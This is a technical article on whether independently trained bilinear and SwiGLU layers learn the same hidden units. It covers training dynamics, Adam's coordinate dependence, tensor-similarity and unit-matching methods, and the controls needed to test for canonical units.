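Most of the theorems on tensor factorization describe gradient flow from tiny weights in a single layer without an activation function. A language model starts from much larger weights, usually has SwiGLU gates, and trains dozens of layers together, typically with the optimizer AdamW and small random batches of text. Some of these differences weaken the case for canonical units. Others could favor particular units for reasons that have little to do with the function. (The derivations and worked examples below that name no source are original.)

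### Starting weights of ordinary size

Standard initialization gives each weight a variance of about one divided by the number of inputs, so that a projection w·x is about as large as the entries of x. A value vector then starts with a length of about 1. In the smallest initializations that Razin and colleagues used, the corresponding length was about 0.016.

A small head start grows little when the units start near length 1. Suppose γ stays at 1 for two units, one with vectors of length 1 and the other with vectors of length 0.99. By the growth law for order-three tensors, the first unit's vectors reach length 2 at t = 0.5, when the second's have reached 1.96, so the lead has grown from one percent to two. When the units started near zero, a one percent lead in the component norm could grow to a ratio of more than eighty to one.

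The units of a wide layer may also barely change direction during training. Suppose H units make random contributions of size 1/√H each, which add up to an output of order one. If the units change in a coordinated way, each has to change by only about 1/√H of its own size to shift the output by one. For 2,048 units, that is about two percent, or a turn of little more than one degree. Such a layer can fit a simple target while every unit keeps nearly its random starting direction, and two runs would then learn the same function with different units. This is the "lazy" regime mentioned earlier.

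Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe how shrinking the starting weights takes training out of the lazy regime, through a transitional one, and into a regime where the network learns in steps. The theorems about few components apply to this last regime. Large learning rates, strong noise, weight decay and long training with the cross-entropy loss can also take a network out of the lazy regime. So training can move a language model's units far from where they began, but the theorems for tiny weights do not predict where they will go.

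### Learning in steps beyond tensor factorizations

The point where all the weights are zero is usually a saddle, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead to a lower loss. Training that starts from small weights stays near this saddle for a while, escapes, and often slows down near other saddles as the loss falls. This happens in many nonlinear networks, but most proofs cover only the first escape.

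Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, study networks whose output scales as a fixed power of their weights. A bilinear layer has this property, with power three. They had shown earlier that weights near zero settle on a direction while they are still tiny. They now prove something similar for later saddles at which some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights. If training starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time, and the inactive neurons' weights remain tiny but converge in direction. In their experiments, gradient descent then escaped to another saddle with newly active neurons, though they did not prove that this happens. Their algorithm, based on this pattern, adds neurons step by step and retrains the whole network after each addition.

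For deep ReLU networks, Bantzis and colleagues prove that the fastest direction of escape from zero has weight matrices close to rank one in the deeper layers. The gap between the first and second singular values grows slowly, like the fourth root of the layer's depth. Early layers can have higher rank, and the first layer has rank two in one of their examples. The theorem covers only the fastest escape direction, and gradient flow may take a slower one. They conjecture that the network then visits a sequence of saddles of increasing rank.

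In a layer of exactly rank one, all the active units have proportional input vectors, so they are copies of one unit up to scale. Bantzis and colleagues describe a similar effect in two-layer networks, where neurons form groups with the same activations. At later saddles, new groups appear or an existing group splits, much like the units that Ge and colleagues saw split.

The first escape may learn a mixture of the target's features rather than any single one. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, analyze deep networks with smooth activation functions, including GELU and Swish (the σ in SwiGLU). These functions are almost linear near zero, so the network can at first learn only the linear part of the target. A network with one output therefore learns a single direction that combines all the target's features. The target and the covariance of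 the inputs fix the features' relative weights in advance. Rawal and DeWeese prove this for targets that correlate with the inputs to first order. They also prove that if r layers start at a small scale ε, the escape time grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2 and like ε^(−(r−2)) for r of three or more. Their simulations matched these predictions closely. The escape time for r = 3 has the same form as the waiting time of a bilinear unit, whose three vectors all start small.

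*Saddle-to-saddle dynamics explains a simplicity bias across neural network architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) covers a wider range of networks. According to Rawal and DeWeese, it explains stepwise learning in linear, ReLU, convolutional and attention networks as movement between invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves once it is on them. In a bilinear layer, the weights for which one particular unit is zero form such a set, as do the weights for which two particular units are identical. Rawal and DeWeese do not list gated MLPs among the architectures covered.

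One theorem does cover SwiGLU. *Awakening of the Buddha* (Akash Kumar, 2026; not Haupt's co-author Akshay Kumar) considers a target that depends on only a few directions of a Gaussian input. In the limit of small starting weights, the input direction to which the network's output is most sensitive moves into the span of those few directions while the loss is still close to its initial value. The theorem requires the target to have a component of degree one, two or three. The result concerns a subspace, and many different sets of units can have their vectors in it.

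Kumar's experiments illustrate the difference. In one, ReLU networks learned the target SiLU(x1)·x2, which is a single SwiGLU unit (SiLU is another name for Swish). By update 200 of 20,000, the input directions they were most sensitive to lay almost entirely in the plane of x1 and x2, and the average alignment score over fifty starts had risen from 0.028 to 0.986. But individual neurons mixed x1 and x2. This mixing is weak evidence about gated layers, because ReLU neurons have to mix the two inputs to make them interact. A SwiGLU layer could learn the same target with one unit that has its gate vector along x1 and its value vector along x2.

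### Gates near zero and away from it

Near z = 0, the common gate functions are

- Swish: z/2 + z²/4 − …
- GELU: z/2 + 0.40 z² − …
- logistic sigmoid: 1/2 + z/4 − …

A SwiGLU unit with tiny weights therefore contributes about ½ p (w·x)(v·x), which is a bilinear unit at half strength. The same is true of GeGLU, the gated MLP with GELU. At z = 0.01, the next term in Swish adds half a percent. But at z = 1 and z = −1, Swish gives 0.73 and −0.27 instead of 0.5 and −0.5. With standard starting weights, z is already about this large at the first step, so there is hardly any stage in which the units behave like bilinear ones.

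A layer with a sigmoid gate instead starts out approximately linear, because each unit contributes about ½ p (w·x). The rotation symmetry of linear networks therefore applies approximately. Early training determines directions for the product PW, but the individual units still depend on the random initialization. The gate vectors become important only later. A ReLU gate has no linear stage, since at every scale it outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise.

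Swish, GELU and ReLU all satisfy σ(z) − σ(−z) = z exactly, which connects gated layers to bilinear ones at any scale. For a layer without bias terms, adding the outputs for x and −x gives

y(x) + y(−x) = Σ_h p_h (w_h·x)(σ(v_h·x) − σ(−v_h·x)) = Σ_h p_h (w_h·x)(v_h·x).

The right side is the output of the bilinear layer with the same weights. So if two gated layers compute the same function, the bilinear layers with their weights also compute the same function. When a symmetrized tensor has only one decomposition, as it does for random weights at ordinary transformer sizes, this fixes the units of the gated layer as well. (In practice, a model may never encounter the input −x, so its training data may not pin down the function that well.)

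The same identity also carries the ambiguities over. The units (p, w, v) and (−p, w, −v) together compute

p (w·x)(σ(v·x) − σ(−v·x)) = p (w·x)(v·x),

so two SwiGLU units can stand in for one bilinear unit exactly. Four SwiGLU units can compute x1² + x2² at any rotation angle, just as two bilinear units can. A gate thus removes the ambiguity only if the layer has no such pairs to spare.

Gated and bilinear layers can end up with similar eigenvectors after training. Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, designed a gate that is roughly proportional to its input for small inputs and flattens for large ones. They trained small image classifiers with AdamW and computed eigenvectors from the gated layer's weights as if it were bilinear. Averaged over five runs, the most important eigenvectors had cosines of at least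 0.95 with those of an actual bilinear layer, and the others had cosines of at least 0.5. Since eigenvectors depend only on the symmetrized tensor, the two layers could still have had quite different units.

### Which lengths stay tied together

In a bilinear layer, gradient flow keeps the differences between the squared lengths of a unit's three vectors constant. For a gated unit, let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output on one example, let z = v·x, and let ⟨…⟩ be the average over the data. Then

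½ d|p|²/dt = −⟨(g·p)(w·x) σ(z)⟩,

½ d|w|²/dt = −⟨(g·p)(w·x) σ(z)⟩,

½ d|v|²/dt = −⟨(g·p)(w·x) z σ′(z)⟩.

The first two lines are equal, so |p|² − |w|² stays constant for any gate. The third line equals them for all data only if zσ′(z) = σ(z). ReLU gates satisfy this condition, so they conserve all the differences, as a bilinear layer does.

Rawal and DeWeese call zσ′(z) − σ(z) the homogeneity defect and show that it controls how far the norms of neighbouring layers drift apart in ordinary deep networks. For Swish, the defect is about z²/4 near zero, never exceeds 0.44, and approaches zero for large positive or negative z. A small SwiGLU unit therefore stays nearly balanced, but the length of its gate vector can drift once z is around 1 or 2. For a sigmoid gate, the defect is −1/2 at z = 0, so the output and value vectors grow together while the gate vector barely changes.

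In a SwiGLU layer, the length of the gate vector affects the function the layer computes, because a longer gate vector makes the gate switch more sharply. Only p and w can be rescaled against each other without changing the output, and gradient flow links only their two lengths.

### Random batches and excess width

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) studies a case with sampling noise, ordinary starting weights and more units than necessary. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, and one-pass SGD uses each example only once. The layer has one output, and all its units are squares (w·x)² with the same fixed output weight. The target has the same form, and its weight vectors are perpendicular.

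This layer has the same rotation symmetry as a linear network, so if the target has more than one unit, no method can recover the target's individual units from the function. Bocchi and colleagues show that in the limit of small steps, training ends at the zero-error solution closest to the random starting weights, because a certain quantity stays constant throughout training. With six units and a three-unit target, the predicted endpoint was accurate, and different random starts led to different endpoints.

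The extra units don't switch off either. At every zero-error solution, the average squared length of the units is the same as at the start, so a network with six units typically uses all six to fit a target with three. Because the output weights are fixed, each unit has only one trainable vector, which appears twice in the unit's output and grows exponentially, as in matrix factorization. This removes the strong competition between units that favors solutions with few components.

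Excess width also speeds up training only slightly. The loss starts on a plateau, and the rate at which it leaves depends on the number of target units, not on the width of the layer. Widening the layer from three units to six increases the fractional drop in the loss at any given time by only about 16 percent.

In this setting, the noise from sampling averages out because the steps are small and the labels are exact. Stronger noise can make the final units independent of the starting weights. Liang and colleagues dispense with the small starting weights that most earlier proofs of this kind needed. They build on a theorem that an infinitely wide layer, trained with weight decay and random noise in every weight, converges to a single distribution of units whatever the starting distribution. Two runs would then reach the same distribution, but because that distribution is unique, it must share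 every symmetry of the problem. For a target such as x1² + x2² with evenly spread inputs, it would have to contain units at all angles equally, so it would not select any pair.

Noise from random batches also differs from noise added to every weight. If a bilinear unit's three vectors are all zero, its gradient is zero on every example, so no choice of batches can move them away from zero, but added noise would.

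### Adam has its own axes

Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. On the first step, this leaves little more than the sign of each entry. Suppose the gradients for two weights are 3 and 1. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to (3, 1), while Adam moves them in proportion to (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again moves in proportion to (1, 1), now in the new coordinates, but rotating its original step would have given (0, 1.41). Rotating the coordinates therefore changes the path Adam takes, which doesn't happen with gradient descent.

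Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, works out which optimizers depend on the choice of hidden coordinates in matrix factorizations. Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do, although reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs has no effect on Adam. Gradient descent does not, and neither do Muon, which sets all nonzero singular values of a weight matrix's update to 1, and "scalar-Adam", a variant of Adam with a single scale for all weights.

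Singh also trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by a rotation of their query and key weights, which determine which tokens an attention head attends to. The rotation does not affect the head's output. Gradient descent kept the copies functionally identical. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products of query and key weights differed by 56 percent.

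Adam weakens the bias toward low rank as well. Singh used nine optimizers to recover a rank-three 40×40 matrix from too few measurements to determine it. At their best learning rates, the four optimizers unaffected by rotating the coordinates had relative errors of at most 0.313 in every run, while the other five had errors of at least 0.337. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at every learning rate that fitted the data. Making Adam's scales gradually more uniform across weights lowered the rank of its solutions. Dependence on coordinates explains only part of Adam's weaker bias, since a version that is unaffected by rotations but keeps some separate scales closed about 30 percent of the gap to scalar-Adam. Muon did well at its best learning rate but poorly at its fastest.

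The growth law suggests why. Under gradient descent, a larger unit gets a larger gradient, so a unit that starts larger also grows faster. That advantage disappears if every weight moves by the same amount per step, whatever its gradient. If two units' vectors start with lengths of 0.01 and 0.005 and grow by the same amount, the second reaches 0.995 when the first reaches 1. Muon reduces the advantage in a similar way, since its update is about equally large in strong and weak directions. Singh's experiments cover matrix factorizations, attention and low-rank adapters for fine-tuning, so whether Adam makes gated layers use more units remains untested.

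The same property could also make units more reproducible. In one example, the target is x1² + x2², the inputs are Gaussian, and the layer has two squared units with output weights fixed at 1. Both units start with the same very small length. The table compares gradient flow, whose endpoint follows from the result of Bocchi and colleagues, with a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

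| Run | Starting angles | Final angles with gradient flow | Final angles with sign updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20° and 100° | 15° and 105° | 45° and 135° |
| Second | 50° and 160° | 60° and 150° | 45° and 135° |

Gradient flow ends at a different pair in each run. Sign updates increase both entries of a unit's vector by equal amounts, so each unit turns toward the nearest diagonal, and both runs find (x1 + x2)²/2 and (x1 − x2)²/2. In half of all random starts, both units turn toward the same diagonal, and the outcome is less simple. But these units depend on the input coordinates, and would rotate with them if the same inputs came in coordinates rotated by 30 degrees. Two independently trained language models have different internal representations, so Adam could align each model's units with that model's own axes without making the units match between models.

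In 2023, Anthropic researchers suspected that Adam creates preferred axes in the residual stream. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supports the weaker claim that Adam exploits the usual coordinates of the weights. Random rotations of a transformer's parameter space make Adam train worse, though some structured rotations do no harm or even help. These results do not establish that Adam moves hidden units to any particular place.

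### Weight decay in AdamW

AdamW applies weight decay separately from Adam's rescaled gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, it multiplies every weight by 0.99997 at each step. After 100,000 steps at this rate, each weight would keep about five percent of its starting value, and the rest would come from later updates. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) notes that the initial weights soon become insignificant if decay is strong or if they are small compared to the updates.

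This removes the random starting directions from the weights, but they still influence the final weights because they helped determine the early updates, which affected all the later ones.

The theorems assume tiny initial weights, which keep the lengths of a unit's vectors p and w nearly equal, but weight decay can also balance them. Gradient flow alone keeps |p|² − |w|² constant. Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared weights to the loss makes this difference shrink like e^(−2λt), so a unit can start with vectors of very different lengths and still end up balanced.

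It is less certain that AdamW favors units with a small sum of squares. With gradient descent, the weights settle where the decay cancels the gradient of the loss. In AdamW, the decay has to cancel a gradient that Adam has rescaled entry by entry, so the weights generally don't settle at the minimum of the penalized loss. The decay step shrinks every weight by the same factor, so any preference for particular coordinates would have to come from Adam's part of the update.

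### Limited data and neighbouring layers

The training loss depends only on how a layer's tensor acts on the inputs that occur in training. Gradient descent changes each value or gate vector only by adding weighted sums of those inputs, so any part of the starting vector that is perpendicular to all of them stays the same. If the inputs to a layer occupied only 300 of 512 dimensions, about 41 percent of a value vector's initial squared length would typically lie in the other 212, where it would not affect the layer's outputs on the training data.

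Normalization adds another restriction, because many transformers rescale the input of each MLP to a fixed length, which makes the sum of the squared inputs constant. With two inputs and x1² + x2² = 2, the function x1² − x2² equals 2x1² − 2. A product unit that computes x1² − x2² and a squared unit that computes 2x1² then differ only by a constant, which a bias term can supply. In 512 dimensions there is still only one such relation, so its effect is much smaller.

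A language model may also need a tensor that is not low rank. Elhage and colleagues argued that networks can represent more features than they have neurons. If a layer needs more components than it has units, there are no spare units for the bias toward few components to switch off. A full layer could still have canonical units, since for random weights the function determines the units even at widths well beyond the usual one. But their uniqueness would then come from the function, not from the implicit bias.

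Depth makes it harder even to say what the target of one layer is. Two successive MLPs f_1 and f_2 turn the residual stream x into

x + f_1(x) + f_2(x + f_1(x)),

which is close to x + f_1(x) + f_2(x) if f_1 changes x only slightly. (This leaves out attention and normalization.) Moving a hidden unit from the first MLP to the second would then hardly change the result. Two runs could therefore learn the same unit in different layers, or divide its strength between layers in different proportions.

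The layers also adapt to each other during training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that pairs of weight matrices along a network's depth align more strongly when weight decay is large, and most strongly in a transformer. As one layer learns a component, the error that drives the others shrinks, so which components each layer still has to learn depends on what the rest of the network has learned.

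## How can one tell whether two trained layers have the same units?

Two runs can end with different hidden units because they learned different functions, or because they stored the same function in different ways. Only the latter bears on whether training selects the units, so a test should compare the functions before it compares the units. (Formulas, examples and controls below that name no source are original.)

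### Comparing the functions

The simplest comparison is the cosine between two vectors, each listing all the weights of one layer. But this cosine changes when units are reordered or signs are flipped in ways that leave every unit's contribution the same. For example, if a layer has units x1² and x2² with output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), listing the units in the opposite order lowers the cosine with the original from 1 to 0. In a balanced layer, reversing the signs of all value and gate vectors lowers it to −1/3. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that comparing raw weights can still work for following one network through training, because the updates do not reorder its units.

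Their alternative, tensor similarity, is the cosine between the symmetrized tensors T and T′ of the two layers:

sim = ⟨T, T′⟩ / (|T||T′|),

where ⟨T, T′⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the products. It equals 1 exactly when the two functions agree up to a positive factor. The symmetrization is essential. The units x1² − x2² and x1² − 4x2², with output vectors (5/3, 1) and (−2/3, 0), compute the same function as the two squares above, but the cosine between the two layer tensors is only 0.80. Averaging each tensor with its swapped copy raises it to 1.

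With 512 inputs and outputs, each tensor has 134 million entries, but there is no need to write them out. Since T is the sum of p_h ⊗ S_h over the hidden units,

⟨T, T′⟩ = Σ_hg (p_h·p′_g) ⟨S_h, S′_g⟩, with

⟨S_h, S′_g⟩ = ½[(w_h·w′_g)(v_h·v′_g) + (w_h·v′_g)(v_h·w′_g)].

The two products in the bracket cover both ways of pairing one unit's two input vectors with the other's, so swapping gate and value makes no difference.

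Two layers can have a similarity close to 1 and still have different units. If s is the similarity, the squared error after the best rescaling of one tensor is a fraction 1 − s² of the other's squared norm, which is two percent at s = 0.99. A few weak units could account for all of that error. In the earlier example with outputs x1² + x2² and 0.001(x1² − x2²), a layer that misses the second output has a similarity of 0.9999995, and its units can be 45 degrees away from the right ones.

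Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also derive a version for random inputs, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. For layers without biases, the average of y(x)·y′(x) over such inputs is

2⟨T, T′⟩ + t·t′,

where t_i = Σ_j T_ijj is the layer's average output. Using this expression in place of ⟨T, T′⟩, also for the norms, gives the cosine between the two layers' outputs over all Gaussian inputs. The two versions equal 1 in the same cases but can differ elsewhere. For the functions x1² and x2², the plain version gives 0, whereas the Gaussian version gives 1/3 because both outputs are always positive.

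Real inputs are not Gaussian. To see how much this matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained small bilinear layers to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine input distributions. Tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with the similarity of actual outputs for eight distributions, but only 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. They explain that many weights then had no influence on the answer but still counted in the similarity. A layer whose inputs occupy only some of their dimensions would have the same problem, because parts of its starting weights remain in the unused dimensions. One remedy is to replace every dot product a·b between input vectors with a·Cb, where C is the average of x ⊗ x over the data, which removes directions that never occur in the data.

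All these formulas require the two layers to have the same input and output coordinates. Two image classifiers with one bilinear layer each do, because their inputs are pixels and their outputs are digits. MLPs in separately trained language models don't share coordinates, so it is safer to compare what their units compute on the same text. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. It pairs the units of two gated MLPs once by the values of the gate projections and once by the values of the other projections, then tests whether the two pairings agree.

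Tensor similarity does not apply directly to gated MLPs, but it can show that two of them compute different functions. If two SwiGLU layers without biases compute the same function, so do the bilinear layers built from their weights. A similarity below 1 between those bilinear layers therefore means the SwiGLU layers differ, but a similarity of 1 does not mean they compute the same function.

### Scoring and pairing the units

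A natural score for unit h of one layer and unit g of the other is the cosine of their output vectors times the cosine of their symmetrized input matrices:

score = [p_h·p′_g / (|p_h||p′_g|)] · [⟨S_h, S′_g⟩ / (|S_h||S′_g|)],

with |S_h|² = ½(|w_h|²|v_h|² + (w_h·v_h)²). It equals 1 exactly when the two units contribute the same thing up to a positive factor.

This measure adapts the factor match score from *Scalable Tensor Factorizations for Incomplete Data* (Acar, Dunlavy and colleagues, 2010), which is used to check whether an algorithm has recovered known components. The original score multiplies the absolute cosines between corresponding vectors. Bilinear layers require two changes. First, the comparison uses the matrix S_h, because comparing w with w and v with v separately would penalize an exchange of gate and value. Second, the cosines keep their signs, because otherwise a unit and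 its exact negative would count as a perfect match. The original score also penalizes differences in component size, but here it is better to report those separately, because two layers may contain the same units at different strengths.

In a SwiGLU layer, the gate and value have different roles, so the score becomes the product of three cosines, which compare the two units' output vectors p, value vectors w and gate vectors v. The score should be zero if the gate cosine is negative. Without this rule, a unit that contributes p (w·x) σ(v·x) would score as a perfect match for one that contributes −p (w·x) σ(−v·x), although the two compute different functions.

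Duplicate units have to be merged before the two layers' units are paired. If one layer computes x1² with one unit and another splits it between two, a one-to-one pairing leaves one of the two copies without a counterpart. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in image networks, where if one network covers a set of face features with six filters and the other with five, the sixth filter is paired with an almost unrelated one. In a bilinear layer, units whose input matrices have a cosine near 1 or −1 can be merged by adding their output vectors with the right scales and signs. Units with negligible |p_h||S_h| can be removed. The tensor similarity between the original layer and the cleaned one should be very close to 1.

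The last step is to choose partners that maximize the total score. The Hungarian algorithm solves this assignment problem without trying every pairing. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) uses it to align the SwiGLU units of two language models. A simpler method gives each unit its best partner, even if several units choose the same one. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares the two methods on autoencoder latents and finds that they agree for the vast majority of latents. Leftover duplicates are a likely reason for the disagreements.

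With more than two runs, comparing them in pairs becomes unwieldy. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) matches each run's hidden units to a common average and repeats the matching as that average changes. It describes each unit by its incoming and outgoing weights joined into one vector. For a bilinear layer, the normalized tensor p_h ⊗ S_h would be a better description, because it doesn't change when one of a unit's vectors grows and another shrinks.

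### One function, two sets of units

The two layers from the beginning of the section show how the stages can give different results. The table gives the score for each pair of units.

| | x1² − x2², output vector (5/3, 1) | x1² − 4x2², output vector (−2/3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| x1², output vector (1, 1) | 0.69 | −0.17 |
| x2², output vector (1, −1) | −0.17 | 0.69 |

The best pairing matches x1² with x1² − x2² and x2² with x1² − 4x2², for an average overlap of 0.69. Before normalization, the four overlaps are 2.67, −0.67, −0.67 and 2.67. They add up to 4, which is the squared norm of each symmetrized tensor, so the tensor similarity is exactly 1. Tensor similarity adds up the overlaps of all pairs, while the pairing includes only one per unit.

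The score of 0.69 comes from pairing squares with differences of two squares, so it doesn't indicate a near match. *All-at-once Optimization for Coupled Matrix and Tensor Factorizations* (2011) counts a recovery as successful if it scores above 0.99^N for N factor matrices, which is 0.97 for three. The size penalty used by Acar and colleagues would lower 0.69 to 0.35 because the two products are almost twice as large as the squares.

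Yet two random units would typically reach only about 0.15 against two others in these dimensions. Compared with that chance level, the squares and the products agree strongly. But units that add up to the same tensor must overlap to some extent even if nothing selects them, so a test needs other controls besides a chance level.

### Four controls

For 2,048 random units with 512 inputs and outputs, the best pairing would average only around 0.001. This baseline is too low for trained layers, whose vectors often concentrate in a few directions. A fairer, shuffled baseline keeps one layer's trained vectors but randomly reassigns its gate and output vectors to different units.

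One test is to build a layer from known units, train several new layers on its outputs, and check whether they recover those units. The known units should be products whose value and gate vectors are all perpendicular to one another, and their output vectors should be perpendicular to one another too. Any mixture of two such units has four nonzero eigenvalues, while a single unit can have at most two. So no other set with the same number of units computes the function, and scores should be close to 1. In 512 dimensions, there is room for 256 of these units. A layer built from perpendicular squares is a useful second test, because its function does not determine its units. For any different positive s and t, the products x1² − s x2² and x1² − t x2² can replace the squares x1² and x2², whatever their output vectors, so agreement between trained layers would have to come from training.

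Planted units may fail to match because of the data or the optimizer. Acar and colleagues planted five components in tensors with ten percent noise. Two or three starts were generally enough to recover them with up to 90 percent of the entries missing, but at 95 percent, scores stayed low for the smallest tensors. In a larger test, one run in ten stopped too early and missed the components. Continuing that run from where it stopped raised its score to 0.9999. So layers that have not finished training can seem to have different units.

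In a linear network or a layer with one output, the units can be rotated without changing the function computed, so two trained layers need not have the same units. Their score can still be high. For the single output x1² + x2², two layers whose pairs of squares differ by a random angle have an average score of 0.82, and the score never falls below 0.5. The linear network that copies two inputs gives the same numbers if the score uses only p and w. So with only a few units, even a score of 0.8 may not indicate selection.

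One test is to train new layers, from different random starts, to reproduce the symmetrized tensor of one trained layer. The new layers all learn the same function, so they can differ only in how they represent it. *Tensor analysis for lipid transport* (2026) does something similar with biological data. It factorizes one tensor repeatedly, clusters the components from all runs, and measures how consistently they recur. Refitting with both gradient descent from small weights and an unrelated method helps show why units recur. If both methods return the same units from every start, the function determines the units, but if only gradient descent does, its implicit bias selects them.

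Zhu and colleagues did such a refit on gated MLPs to test whether it would defeat their method. They replaced each of the 32 MLPs of a fine-tuned Llama 2 model, one at a time, with a randomly initialized MLP of twice the width, and trained it to imitate the one it replaced on Gaussian inputs. The new units still corresponded to those of the original Llama 2, with a p-value-like statistic below 10⁻³⁰⁷ for the first layer. This is good evidence that these functions constrain their units, but weaker evidence that they fix all of them. With 22,000 units, a rank correlation of about 0.25 is enough to produce so small a value, and we would expect that correlation if a quarter of the units paired up consistently and the rest at random.

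Two layers' units can also match because of the coordinate system, since Adam can turn units toward the input axes. One can test for this by training some runs on rotated inputs and rotating their units back before the comparison. If the units no longer match, the original match came from Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes.

### Reading the results

The table assumes that the planted units matched and that the scores are judged against the other controls.

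| Functions of separate runs | Units of separate runs | Refits of one tensor | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Match | Match with every method | The function fixes the units |
| Same | Match | Match only with gradient descent | Training selects among several possible sets |
| Same | Differ | Differ | Neither the function nor training fixes the units |
| Same | Differ | Match | The functions may differ in weak units, or the original training had other influences |
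| Different | Differ | Match | Each function may have canonical units, but the runs learned different functions |
| Different | Differ | Differ | The units are undetermined even for a single function |

When two layers compute different functions, a failure to match is no evidence against canonical units, but refitting each function can still settle whether it has its own set. Pairing the units can also show which ones the layers share, since they may share only some. If each layer has ten equally strong, mutually perpendicular units and they share nine, the tensor similarity and the average score are both 0.9. Units can also match perfectly when the functions are far apart. If two layers have the same two perpendicular units, with strengths 10 and 1 in one layer and 1 and 10 in the other, their tensor similarity is only 0.2.

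If the functions agree but the units do not, groups of units may still correspond. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2018) represents each unit by its activations on a set of inputs. Two groups match if every unit in either group is, within a set tolerance, a weighted sum of the units in the other. The paper's algorithm starts with all the units, repeatedly removes those that the other network cannot express, and then looks for the smallest matching groups. In the worked example, it would find no matches between single units, but it would match the pair of units in one layer with the pair in the other, because x1² and x2² span the same functions as x1² − x2² and x1² − 4x2².

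However, this method can fail to match layers that compute the same function. For example, one layer might compute x1² − x2² as the product (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2), and another as a weighted sum of x1² and x2². Neither square is a multiple of the product, so the groups do not match.

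## Do independent training runs arrive at matching units?

No published study appears to have paired the hidden units of independently trained bilinear layers and scored the pairs. For gated layers there is one indirect test, which suggests that few units match, if any. Other work compares the functions that separate runs learn, or the neurons of networks without gates. (The calculations below that name no source are original.)

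### Digit classifiers with similar eigenvectors

The closest comparison for bilinear layers comes from Pearce and colleagues, who trained MNIST classifiers of several sizes, with five runs per size. Each model has an embedding matrix that transforms the pixels, one bilinear layer, and a final matrix that turns the layer's output into ten digit scores. For each digit, they computed the eigenvectors of the layer's symmetric matrix, ordered them by eigenvalue size, and compared eigenvectors in the same position across runs.

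The top eigenvectors of models of the same size had cosine similarities between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity was generally higher for larger models. Models of different sizes also had very similar accuracy when only their first few eigenvectors were kept. In an appendix, Pearce and colleagues compared models of other sizes with one of dimension 300 and found that the leading eigenvectors were mostly similar when the sizes were close. Narrow models tended to have a lower rank.

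These cosines are high compared with the typical value of about 0.03 for two random directions among 784 pixels. Eigenvectors for different digits would be a fairer baseline, because digit images share many pixels, and these eigenvectors can also overlap noticeably. But each eigenvector enters the function as a square, and the overlap between two squares is the squared cosine, here 0.64 to 0.81. The runs seem to learn related but different functions.

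Low cosines further down the list would be harder to interpret. Suppose a digit's matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.95. Adding 0.02 to both off-diagonal entries changes the matrix by two percent but rotates the eigenvectors by 19 degrees. Two runs can therefore learn almost the same function and still have different eigenvectors where the eigenvalues are close.

Pearce and colleagues added noise to the pixels during training, which may have helped the runs agree. Without the noise, the eigenvectors also put weight on outlying pixels that few digits use, and what a model learns about those pixels could easily vary from run to run.

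None of this tells us whether the hidden units agree, because every set of units that computes the same function has the same eigenvectors. In the earlier two-output example, the two squares and the two products would be indistinguishable by this measure. (How a model divides its work between the embedding and the bilinear layer can also affect the eigenvectors.)

Eigenvectors also differ from hidden units in form. The eigenvectors for a given digit are perpendicular to each other by construction, but hidden units need not be. Each eigenvector belongs to one digit, while a hidden unit usually affects all ten digit scores through its single output vector.

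The units are easier to predict in one of their tasks, where the model has to decide whether an image resembles a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. Pearce and colleagues found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computes the similarity to the target image. A single hidden unit that squares this similarity could perform most of the computation. Every run might learn that unit, split it among several copies, or build it from larger units that partly cancel. The eigenvector would look the same in all three cases.

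They also trained bilinear language models with up to 335 million parameters, but did not compare any of these across seeds.

### A change in function that two runs share

The main experiments by Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues follow single networks through training. In one, a bilinear classifier learns to read house numbers from the SVHN dataset, starting with the digits 0 to 4 and adding one digit at each stage. After a control stage with all ten digits, the researchers remove the 9s from the training data and later put them back. Tensor similarity, the cosine between symmetrized tensors, separates the checkpoints trained with 9s from those trained without them. Another experiment tracks 101 checkpoints of an attention-only language model trained on The Pile, a large collection of text. This model has no MLP units to compare.

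Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues do compare independent runs in an appendix. They trained a second SVHN model from a different seed and on a different subset of the images. They saved its tensor after it had learned the digits 0 to 8 and again after further training on all ten, then subtracted the earlier tensor from the later one. The difference represents how the second model changed as it learned to recognize 9s. The first model's similarity to this difference dropped when 9s were removed from its training data and recovered when they were restored. The pattern was clearest in the part of the tensor that produces the score for 9.

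So the two models changed their functions in related ways when they learned the same digit. As with the eigenvectors, this could happen whatever hidden units each model used.

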